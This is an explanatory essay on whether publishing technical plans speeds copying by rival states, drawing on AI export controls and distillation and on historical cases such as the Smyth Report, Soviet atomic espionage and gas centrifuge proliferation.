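# Does publishing detailed research plans help states copy the work? Historical cases and frontier AI methods

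## What it means for a published plan to be copied

Scientists and engineers publish plans and methods so that others can check, fund and build on them, but rivals can read them too. Since the Second World War, governments have worried that a foreign state will use published technical work to reach the same capability sooner. They worried first about nuclear weapons and later about spacecraft, encryption and viruses. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same worry about their training methods, meaning the procedures, architectures and settings that produce a model. Whether publication speeds up copying, and by how much, is a historical question, but answering it requires some definitions.

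The question has become pressing for AI because governments now treat AI methods as strategic goods. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. Exporters would need a licence for the weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model), source code, architecture design and training optimisation techniques of the largest or most capable models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A month later, the licensing rules were still a draft, but exporters already had to register, according to the Chinese law firm JT&N in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

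The draft controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to a ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A laboratory that publishes a method before the rules take effect would therefore not need a licence to export it, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive to rush releases. Other firms are releasing less. Alibaba unveiled the latest model in its Qwen series without the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Frontier developers already commonly withhold some details of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes public knowledge of how developers build most of the advanced models as limited, partly because developers protect trade secrets.

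### What a laboratory can publish

A research plan states the goals, approach and steps before anyone does the work, and a report of results comes afterwards. Together, they can disclose five things, listed here roughly from least to most useful to a copier.

- A goal with a date. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the heads of the leading AI companies expect AI as capable as human experts across many fields within two to five years. A foreign government can take from this what to fund and how urgently, and nothing about how to build it.
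- An existence proof, which is the knowledge that the thing is possible, without the knowledge of how. It removes the risk of spending years on something that cannot work.
- A general approach: which of several candidate roads led to success.
- A detailed method, with the dimensions, ingredients, settings and order of steps that a competent team would need to repeat the work.
- The finished artefact. For AI this means the weights. Whoever holds them has the model's capabilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner gives as the price of making it.

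A plan in the strict sense can include a goal, an approach and even a detailed method, but it can't show that the goal is achievable, because nobody has achieved it yet. Anyone who follows the plan takes the risk that it is wrong.

The items at the top of the list are also not strictly ordered. Open weights show a model's structure but not the training data, the code that prepares the data or the training code, as ChinaTalk points out. Someone with the weights can therefore run and modify this year's model without knowing how to train next year's, which someone with the method can do given enough computing power ("compute"). The two overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. The study uses "algorithmic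 insights" to mean the know-how that improves AI systems.

The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, summarizes an old disagreement about which level of detail matters most. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, guarded the most technical secrets, while his opponents in the late 1940s stressed how much time a rival would save by knowing the general outline. For AI, the difference between outline and detail may be unusually small. Toner observes that the secrets of model training often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one.

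### The other routes

Publication is one way for knowledge to reach a rival. There are at least five others, and all of them operate in AI today.

- Espionage and theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about AI chips, while he worked at Google. Both cases are in Toner's testimony.
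- Hiring. Researchers change employers and countries and take what they know with them. Contracts can forbid them to disclose particular facts, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such contracts do not stop the spread of methods and general expertise. It also cites research that put the share of top AI researchers with Chinese undergraduate backgrounds at 47% in 2022.
- Purchase, whether of a licence, a machine or a whole company. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore; after a Chinese security review the parties had to undo it, as ChinaTalk recounts.
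- Access to the product. A customer can take a machine apart, or question a model and train another on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributed over 16 million such interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms. Toner finds the practice well evidenced and its benefit much less so: distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training, but it cannot steal a model whole, and public information does not settle how much it has helped.
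- Independent discovery. Two groups that start from the same earlier work often arrive at the same idea. The second group then has the capability without having replicated anything, because replication means following, wholly or partly, what another group did.

Unpublished knowledge also leaks out of laboratories. Employees give things away in casual conversation and conference talks, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes of this sort as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. It is hard to say how quickly knowledge spreads this way. An informal estimate in Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* equates the knowledge gained inside an AI company with public information from about 2.5 months in the future. This is one researcher's judgement about information relevant to AI safety, broadly in line with what company staff told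 the author, and not a measured leak rate for training methods. If it were roughly right for training methods too, publishing them would often make the knowledge available only a few months earlier, rather than years earlier.

### What a reader needs besides the document

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, such as a formula, a drawing, or a list of settings. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice or from someone who already has it. A welding manual gives the current and the angle of the rod, but a beginner who follows it still makes bad joints for some weeks. Similarly, an AI paper can give every setting of a training run but leave out how an experienced engineer can tell from the shape of a training curve that the run is about to fail.

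Unwritten knowledge is not always tacit. An AI laboratory could explain much of what it keeps to itself in an email, but chooses not to. Secrecy protects this knowledge until someone reveals it. Tacit skill has some protection even after full publication, until the people who have it go to work elsewhere.

Readers also differ in absorptive capacity, which is an organisation's ability to find, understand and use knowledge made elsewhere. It requires people who read the right journals in the right language and can tell a sound result from a bad one, as well as laboratories in which to try it. The programmes best able to exploit a document are therefore often those closest to working it out themselves. Weak programmes have the most to learn from it but may be able to use very little.

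A programme's bottleneck is the input whose shortage determines when it finishes. Toner says stolen chip designs, for example, are of limited use to anyone without access to leading-edge factories, and a single Taiwanese company operates nearly all of them. If a country's bottleneck is factories, better designs won't help it produce the chip sooner.

In AI training, a better method often reduces the need for the scarce input, compute, whereas a better bomb design usually does not ease the shortage of fuel unless it needs less of it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to ChinaTalk, which describes China as short of compute. If a capability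 took twice that under the old method, a firm at the Chinese maximum would have to wait for more chips, but a published method that halved the requirement would let it start at once. A method that reduces compute only in much larger runs would not help that firm.

### Whose copy counts

A programme is state-run when a government agency or a government's own institute does the work. It is state-sponsored when a government pays another organisation, such as a university or a contractor, to do it. Both are state-funded. A private company in a rival country that copies a method with private money is foreign but not state-funded, even if its government welcomes the result.

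State control is different from state funding, though the two are easily confused. Beijing has ordered Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to get government approval before it takes foreign venture capital, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. The order is evidence that the government controls whose money the firm may accept, but not that it funds the firm. Companies with a state investment fund among their shareholders are harder to classify, and for those it is useful to know how much of the particular project public money paid for.

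A private firm's copy can still matter to its state, which may later buy the product, requisition it or hire the firm's staff. But showing that the state did so requires separate evidence.

### The test: time saved

The quantity of interest is how much sooner a programme succeeded with the publication than it would have without it. The publication cannot have saved more time than the programme would otherwise have taken to get the same knowledge in usable form another way. It saved no time if something other than a lack of that knowledge was holding the programme back.

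To illustrate the limits, suppose a government is building a reactor. Its engineers have twelve months of design work left when a foreign laboratory publishes a report containing the complete design. Unknown to the engineers, a spy would have delivered the same drawings four months later. Construction takes ten months once they have a design. Meanwhile, a separate plant makes the fuel.

The report saved at most four months, not the full 12 months of design work. The reactor is ready in month 10 with the report and in month 14 without it, because the spy's drawings would have arrived in month 4 anyway. The actual saving could be smaller, depending on when the fuel is ready.

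| Fuel ready | Start-up with the report | Start-up without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 months |
| Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) generalizes the same arithmetic for the release of AI weights. When several routes lead to the same knowledge, it is available as soon as the fastest route is finished, so T = min(T₁, T₂, …). When prerequisites are developed in parallel, such as the reactor and its fuel, they are all complete only when the last one is finished. When steps must follow one another, their durations add up.

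Real routes don't succeed on fixed dates, so Commey gives each a constant chance of success per unit of time, and these rates add. If home design would take 12 months on average and espionage four, the combined monthly rate is 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3, and the average wait falls to three months. The probability that neither has succeeded after a year is e⁻⁴, about 2%. Several mediocre alternatives can therefore make a published document nearly redundant within a year. The exact numbers are less reliable than this conclusion, because design work is not as likely to finish in its first month as in its eleventh, and because the model assumes that the routes are independent, whereas one spy scandal can tighten hiring, visas and computer security together.

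Commey also distinguishes obtaining something from being able to use it, which matters for stolen papers. If the reactor's managers suspect that the spy's drawings were planted and spend three months checking them, espionage supplies usable knowledge in month 7. An openly published report that the managers trusted could then save up to seven months instead of four. If they would spend just as long checking the report, it could still save at most four.

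### Why likeness and collection prove little

Two machines may look alike because one team read the other's paper, but also because both teams had to satisfy the same physics, because a spy or former employee passed on the design, or because engineers took apart a purchased example. Machines can even look alike when there was no published method to follow. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 resembles an American forerunner whose developer had withheld its technique. A publication can also help a team whose design looks different. For example, a team that learns from a paper that three approaches don't work can save a year, even though nothing in the finished machine shows it.

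Evidence that a state collected a published plan is even weaker evidence that it copied the work. A stamped copy in a ministry's archive shows that somebody acquired the document, and perhaps when. It doesn't show whether an engineer read it, whether the programme already had the same facts (the Soviet bomb project had many from its spies), or whether the programme needed more knowledge at all or was waiting for materials such as metal.

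Better evidence is dated and comes from inside the programme, such as a design that changed in the weeks after the document arrived, minutes in which engineers cite it to settle an argument, or a schedule that shows what the project was waiting for. Even then, nobody can observe when the programme would have succeeded without the publication, so a careful estimate of the time saved is a range with an upper limit. The upper limit is usually the easier part to establish, because a single dated alternative, such as a spy's delivery of the same drawings, is enough to set it.

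## The Smyth Report and the Soviet atomic bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States government published a history of its atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, soon known as the Smyth Report. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Soviet spies had been sending Moscow much of the same information, and a good deal more, since 1941, so the report is a less clear example of a publication helping a rival state than the timing suggests. Physicists had begun arguing among themselves about whether to publish such information before any government took an interest.

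### The physicists' attempt at silence

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, particles in the atomic nucleus, could split uranium. If each split (fission) released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and this chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, had worried about such reactions since 1933. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

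Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used the physicists' letters and cables to reconstruct what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought secrecy absurd but agreed to accept a majority decision, and in March the Columbia group asked a journal to hold back its papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted the plan would work.

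Joliot refused to keep his group's results secret. The group had already published that fission releases neutrons, and he disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. They needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had also wrongly announced that a group in Washington had beaten them to their result, so the secret seemed to be out.

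On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote independently to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Because these reactions are dated, they are unusually good evidence that a publication led states to start programmes. It is harder to say how much earlier the programmes started as a result. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this difficult experiment at the time, so a pact between them could have kept the number out of print for a while. But the general idea was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes it as common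 knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

The second attempt went better. After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, while the Americans carried on. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor in February 1940. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he complied after a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step toward making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he had set up under the National Academy of Sciences. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government involvement.

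Fermi's carbon measurement is the strongest case for withholding results. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon was the cheap candidate. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, got it wrong and abandoned carbon for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Seeing Fermi's number would have given them a reason to check their own. They might still not have built a bomb, since the German leadership never put large resources into one. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

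Soviet physicists made good use of published research. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee working in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the smallest quantity of material that would explode, and later recalled wondering whether he should. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used it in calculations that pointed to kilograms of uranium rather than tons, and Holloway says they stressed how important it had been to them. They had not published their result when Germany invaded in June 1941. Four months earlier, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had argued for military work on atomic energy, basing his case on recent research papers, most of them foreign.

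Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the war, looked through foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Flyorov was right about what the silence meant, but he was not the first to alert Moscow. In October 1941, a Soviet agent in London had sent the MAUD report, a secret British study that judged a bomb feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and did not act on it. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. His order was based on a draft by another physicist, Abram Ioffe. A review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether Flyorov's letter would have made any difference by itself.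 The letter shows that an expert can detect a publication blackout, but it is poor evidence that the blackout sped up the Soviet bomb.

### Why the Americans published

Smyth was commissioned to write the report in March 1944, as he recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). Some officials wanted a report because they thought the public had to understand the bomb before it could judge what to do about it. Those in charge of secrecy wanted one because, they argued, too many people had worked on the project for complete silence to last, and a generous official account would set the limit on what anyone could say. In the preface, Groves, the head of the project, threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. A senior scientific adviser checked the draft paragraph by paragraph, and President Truman approved its release after the bombings.

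A foreign government could learn from the Smyth Report that the Americans had pursued five ways of producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Four separated the useful form of uranium from the common one, and the fifth made plutonium in reactors. All five had worked as far as the Americans took them, though they had dropped one, the centrifuge, at the pilot stage. The report also showed roughly how large the factories were. Without it, a government would have had to spend a great deal of money to learn this.

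The report gave no instructions for building a bomb. Smyth cited the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium at the Oak Ridge plant as an example of what he had withheld. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, points to larger gaps. Smyth concentrated on physics and largely left out the harder chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, along with the problem of making the weapon detonate. She calls the result misinformation. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a published reply that the contents were accurate and that the purpose was to show project staff and journalists where secrecy began. He is right that "misinformation" is the wrong word, but they agree that a reader had to find the missing parts elsewhere.

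Outsiders soon tried to fill some of the gaps in the report. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. The son of one member recounts that security concerns delayed publication from 1946 to 1948 and that officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. So the report gave competent people a good start. In the Nth Country Experiment, the American government later tested how far such people could get without secret material.

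Groves and his critics disagreed about how much the Smyth Report's broad outline of the work, as opposed to its details, would help rivals. Groves believed that rivals would get the outline from the newspapers anyway. His critics replied that the outline would point rivals to the right approach, and that anyone who followed it would work out the details. Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* judges the critics "more right than wrong" for the late 1940s.

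Smyth thought that both sides were arguing about something secondary. The basic science had been public since 1940, and he considered Hiroshima "the great disclosure" because it proved that a bomb could work. He added that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States never released official information about its own. But he was defending his own report, and a state that already has reactors, trained physicists and a fission bomb is much better placed to build the next weapon unaided. His point about Hiroshima is still strong, because after 6 August 1945 withholding publications could not hide the fact that a bomb was possible.

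### The sentence about poisoning

One detail in the report is unusually easy to trace. The Army first issued the text in August 1945 as a lithoprint, a cheaply reproduced typescript. One sentence in it said that unforeseen poisoning "very nearly prevents operation" of the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Poisoning occurs when some products of fission absorb neutrons and so hinder the chain reaction. Groves had regarded the problem as a borderline secret. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence.

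The Soviet government had the report translated and distributed it widely. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, examined the translation in 1948. The Russian editors said they had worked from the Princeton edition, and the text supported this, yet it contained the deleted sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had screened the report in great detail. He wrote that any slip the Americans had hoped nobody would notice had very probably been noticed, and that the information about poisoning was certainly compromised.

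This has become an argument against visible deletion, because removing a passage after publication shows anyone who has both versions that it is important. The lithoprint wasn't hard to get. The usual figure for its print run is 1,000 copies, but the collector Michael Zinman, commenting on Graham's article, reports that Kramish told him there were three batches of 2,000.

Kramish did not mention that the sentence appeared in other editions. A reader who later compared several copies found it in the British government's 1945 edition and in a 1947 reprint by the US Government Printing Office. If the deletion was a security measure, nobody applied it consistently. A Soviet translator could have found the sentence in the British edition without seeing the lithoprint. Somebody in Moscow evidently compared editions, as Kramish said, but perhaps only to produce a complete translation. There is no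 evidence that the deletion itself drew the translator's attention to the sentence.

In 1962 Smyth listed the neutron absorption of xenon, which had caused the trouble at Hanford, among the major secrets his report had kept. He was correct in a narrow sense, because the sentence about Hanford didn't name xenon or give its properties. But a reactor designer who knew that some fission product had nearly stopped Hanford would know to look for it.

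The evidence proves that Soviet readers studied the report carefully, but it is unknown whether any Soviet engineer changed a reactor design because of the sentence.

### What Moscow already had

Soviet espionage is much better documented than Soviet use of the report. The two most important Soviet sources inside the American project were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, and Ted Hall, an American who volunteered to spy at the age of 19. Both were physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and both acted mainly from political conviction. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in all.

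| What a rival needed to know | In the Smyth Report | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| That a bomb can work | Yes | MAUD report, October 1941; Hiroshima |
| Ways of separating uranium | In outline | Data from Fuchs and Hall by May 1945; Oak Ridge plant designs from another spy |
| How to make plutonium in reactors | In outline | Intelligence from Fuchs and others, including data on a Canadian reactor |
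| That poisoning nearly stopped Hanford | One sentence, in some editions | Unclear |
| How to design the plutonium bomb | No | Detailed descriptions from Fuchs and Hall |

In a 1994 note for the Cold War International History Project on his sources, Holloway describes a report based on Fuchs's information that set out the design of the first American test device. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and Khariton, who ran its weapons laboratory, based the first Soviet bomb on it. Hall's separate account also mattered, because men who feared execution if the test failed wanted assurance that the drawings were not an American trick.

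The report, then, can have contained little that was new to Kurchatov himself. He could not tell most of his staff about the spies, so he proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into seminars, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) recounts from Holloway's book. His colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition. But any of them could read, cite and argue about the Smyth Report. Gordin describes it as a general guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for many thousands of engineers and workers new to the field. Espionage could least easily have replaced the report as a primer, since giving secret documents to a whole workforce would have exposed their source.

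The Smyth Report reached even a Soviet labour camp, according to the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, which historians treat with some caution, he writes that he had the book for two nights in the camp and then lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail. He had forgotten parts of it and not understood others. One of his listeners, the radiation biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, filled some of the gaps, though he had not seen the book and knew nothing of the bomb. If the story is true, it is a small example of absorptive capacity.

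### How much time the report can have saved

The report had little influence on the Soviet decision to build the bomb quickly. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin created a special committee to run the work on 20 August 1945, eight days after the Americans published the report. The bombing of Hiroshima explains that timing better than the report does. Three Soviet officials who attended the Potsdam conference in July, when the report was still secret, recalled Stalin saying there that the project needed to speed up.

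After August the programme had political backing and, through its spies, a bomb design, but it lacked uranium. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get enough of it, and that they found the large deposits in their zone of Germany only in 1946. Khariton had earlier tracked down about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

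The programme next needed plutonium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but technical problems then closed the first production reactor for a year, and the test took place on 29 August 1949. The programme produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. It lacked material for much of this period, so a better document about bomb design would not have made the test happen sooner.

The Smyth Report did cover the production of fissile material, which the Soviet Union was short of. Its list of successful methods would have been most useful to a government that could pursue only one of them. But the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every method at once, so knowing which ones worked saved it little effort. Soviet engineers still had to make the methods work in their own factories, and the report gave little detail on how to do that.

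Estimates of what the spies contributed differ widely. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that intelligence saved two to three years, based on informed judgement rather than a model. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists repeatedly checked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty. Checking a design probably takes less time than inventing one, so the intelligence probably saved some time. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, objects to accounts that make spies the fathers of the Soviet bomb. He stresses the strength of Soviet nuclear physics before the war and the state's ability to direct people and money to the project afterwards.

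American forecasts do not help decide between these views. A CIA history records that on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The four-year difference reflects how little the analysts knew about the Soviet programme, including its uranium supply, so it should not be read as time saved by leaks.

Holloway's estimate of two to three years and Gordin's doubt both concern espionage, not the Smyth Report. The report's effect can't be found by subtracting that of espionage, because the two supplied some of the same information. Most of what the report offered the Soviet project's leaders had arrived months earlier through Fuchs and Hall, without whom it would have been far more useful to Moscow. Smyth thought it "quite impossible" to say how much other countries had gained from either source. The report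 may have saved the Soviets no time. If it did save time, it most plausibly did so by helping to train the workforce, and the wait for uranium and plutonium makes a saving of months more believable than one of years.

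## Gas centrifuge reports and later enrichment programmes

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier, more common isotope drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers link many together and pass the gas through them until it is rich enough.

American bomb-makers had dropped the gas centrifuge during the war, partly because their trial machines kept breaking down. In July 1960 an unclassified American report described a cheap and reliable centrifuge, which would ease the shortage of fissile material that had delayed the Soviet bomb.

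### From a prisoner's memory to a public report

The working centrifuge came from the Soviet Union. Soviet forces had taken Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, prisoner during the war and put him to work on centrifuges with other captives. According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, they began to solve the problems that had defeated the Americans. Zippe went home in 1956. The Soviets did not let him take any notes with him, but he said, "I had it in my head" (Electricity Forum, *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*). At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished by how far behind Western researchers were.

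The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) brought Zippe to Washington in 1957 for a full briefing. In 1958 it recruited him to repeat his Soviet centrifuge work at the University of Virginia, and within two years his small laboratory had produced strong evidence of what the centrifuge could do, according to the National Security Archive. The project was unclassified, and Zippe later recalled an agreement to exchange information about it freely with Degussa, a German company he had worked for. His main report was therefore published openly, but the project's managers kept secret a separate paper on linking centrifuges together. The AEC then wanted him to change his citizenship and join its secret work, but he refused and returned to Europe.

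The knowledge had entered the United States in the memory of a skilled man. After July 1960 it could travel on paper.

### Closing a field that was already open

American officials were worried about the centrifuge before the report came out. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, warned a colleague that it would give an "unfriendly nation" a way to separate uranium with little energy (Marshall, 1959, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*). Two months later Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the AEC, estimated that Germany or Sweden would need about five years to produce weapon-grade uranium this way, Israel or Brazil six and a half, and Cuba or Egypt eight. Cuba and Egypt could do it only with help from an industrial country.

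In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy about centrifuge research. Burr's documents show that the request came late, because German researchers had already published widely, including data on linked machines. The British doubted that classification could work, because a country might already be able to use the open literature to make weapon-grade uranium, if inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, was more hopeful because he thought that nobody had yet released the practical know-how, and that restricting it might be the key to making secrecy work.

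Each government also needed the others to act. Under German law, for example, West Germany could not classify its own work if the British or Dutch left theirs open. By early 1961 the four governments had reached an informal understanding, later known as the "gentlemen's agreement". It covered new developments but could not withdraw anything already published.

A trade magazine reported the American request in August 1960, and in October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran the story on their front pages, with headlines about a cheaper route to the bomb. Burr notes that this coverage of the negotiations made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. Anyone who had missed Zippe's report now had a reason to look for it, although it is unclear whether any government started a programme because of the headlines.

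At a closed congressional briefing that August, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil, which had bought three small centrifuges from a German firm, was really unable to reproduce them. Marshall said Brazil lacked the knowledge to do so. He seems to have been right for a long time, since Brazil did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 1987. Its design then looked very similar to one that German engineers had shared with Iraq, which leaves some doubt about how much of it Brazil developed itself.

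### Kemp's survey

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, makes the strongest case that public information was enough. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly every state could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

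The counts vary a little between accounts. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with what Kemp calls a minimum of technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that 13 of 20 programmes needed no outside help and that several others could have managed alone. On either count, well over half of the countries developed centrifuges largely by themselves.

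Centrifuge teams could be small. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of a 1960s centrifuge plant with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which had some 12,000 workers at its peak. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Some real programmes began on this scale. Australia's started with two engineers and had between three and six researchers in its first three years. People familiar with Brazil's early effort put its staff at between ten and twenty, but it later grew to more than a hundred. The size of a founding team therefore understates the work needed to get from a first machine to a plant.

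The category "without outside help" makes the effect of publication hard to judge. It excludes programmes that used foreign engineers or smuggled parts, but includes those that worked from foreign reports. Documents could therefore have mattered most in these programmes, but so could independent discovery. The British programme did draw on Zippe's report, but British officials had also received briefings from Virginia, so even in that case it is difficult to say what the report contributed.

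Iraq is a harder case for Kemp. Mahdi Obeidi, who directed its centrifuge programme, claimed that he got a copy of Zippe's report from an Italian on the original distribution list. If so, Iraq had the report, plenty of money, and a government that badly wanted the programme to succeed. Yet Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) report in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that the programme floundered until German engineers came to help. Kemp explains this by arguing that some states, including Libya and possibly Iraq, cannot run a research and development programme. This is plausible, but it limits his claim to states that were already good at organising engineers.

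### What the documents left out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on the recollections of weapons designers. They reasoned that the weapons would be "uninvented", in a qualified sense, if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, because the tacit knowledge would die with the last designers. The books and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

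Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that the first bomb-makers badly misjudged the job. The two recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

This argument is about bombs, and it would apply to centrifuges only if they also needed skills that are rare outside the field. Zippe's career fits it well, since the AEC got its machine by hiring him. But Kemp can reply that people can also acquire tacit skills in other ways. In the 1950s, building a centrifuge took tools and methods at the limit of engineering, but ordinary industry has since moved well past them. An engineer who has spent ten years on other fast-rotating machinery already has much of the skill,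 without having learned it from Zippe. If so, the same report becomes easier to use every decade.

Pakistan chose a faster route through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how he gained access to Urenco's technology there and learned from experienced centrifuge scientists. He copied designs and used the contacts he had made. Pakistan had other information about centrifuges, but Burr gives Khan's organisation a central role. Even the stolen designs were not enough by themselves, so Pakistan set up secret networks to buy equipment and parts abroad.

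Pakistan's choice shows that it expected stealing designs and buying parts to work better than relying on the open literature, and it was probably right about speed. This doesn't refute Kemp, because it doesn't show that the open literature would have failed. The stolen designs were also more advanced than the basic machine, which suggests that the 1960 agreement had kept valuable information out of print before a spy stole it.

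A programme that receives an ambitious design can spend years trying to make it work when a simpler one would have been enough. A. Q. Khan's network later sold equipment and designs to Iran, and the historian Feroz Khan believes that they gave Iran a head start. But Kemp argues that Iran would have done better with the simpler machine that Zippe had made public.

Better access to information hasn't been enough to make nuclear weapons projects succeed. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted every dedicated project launched before 1970 as a success, with an average time to a weapon of about seven years. Only three of the ten launched since then had succeeded. If knowledge and technology mattered most, the later projects should have been faster and failed less often. However, they also faced much more foreign pressure, so the comparison can't show that documents lost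 their value.

### The Nth Country Experiment

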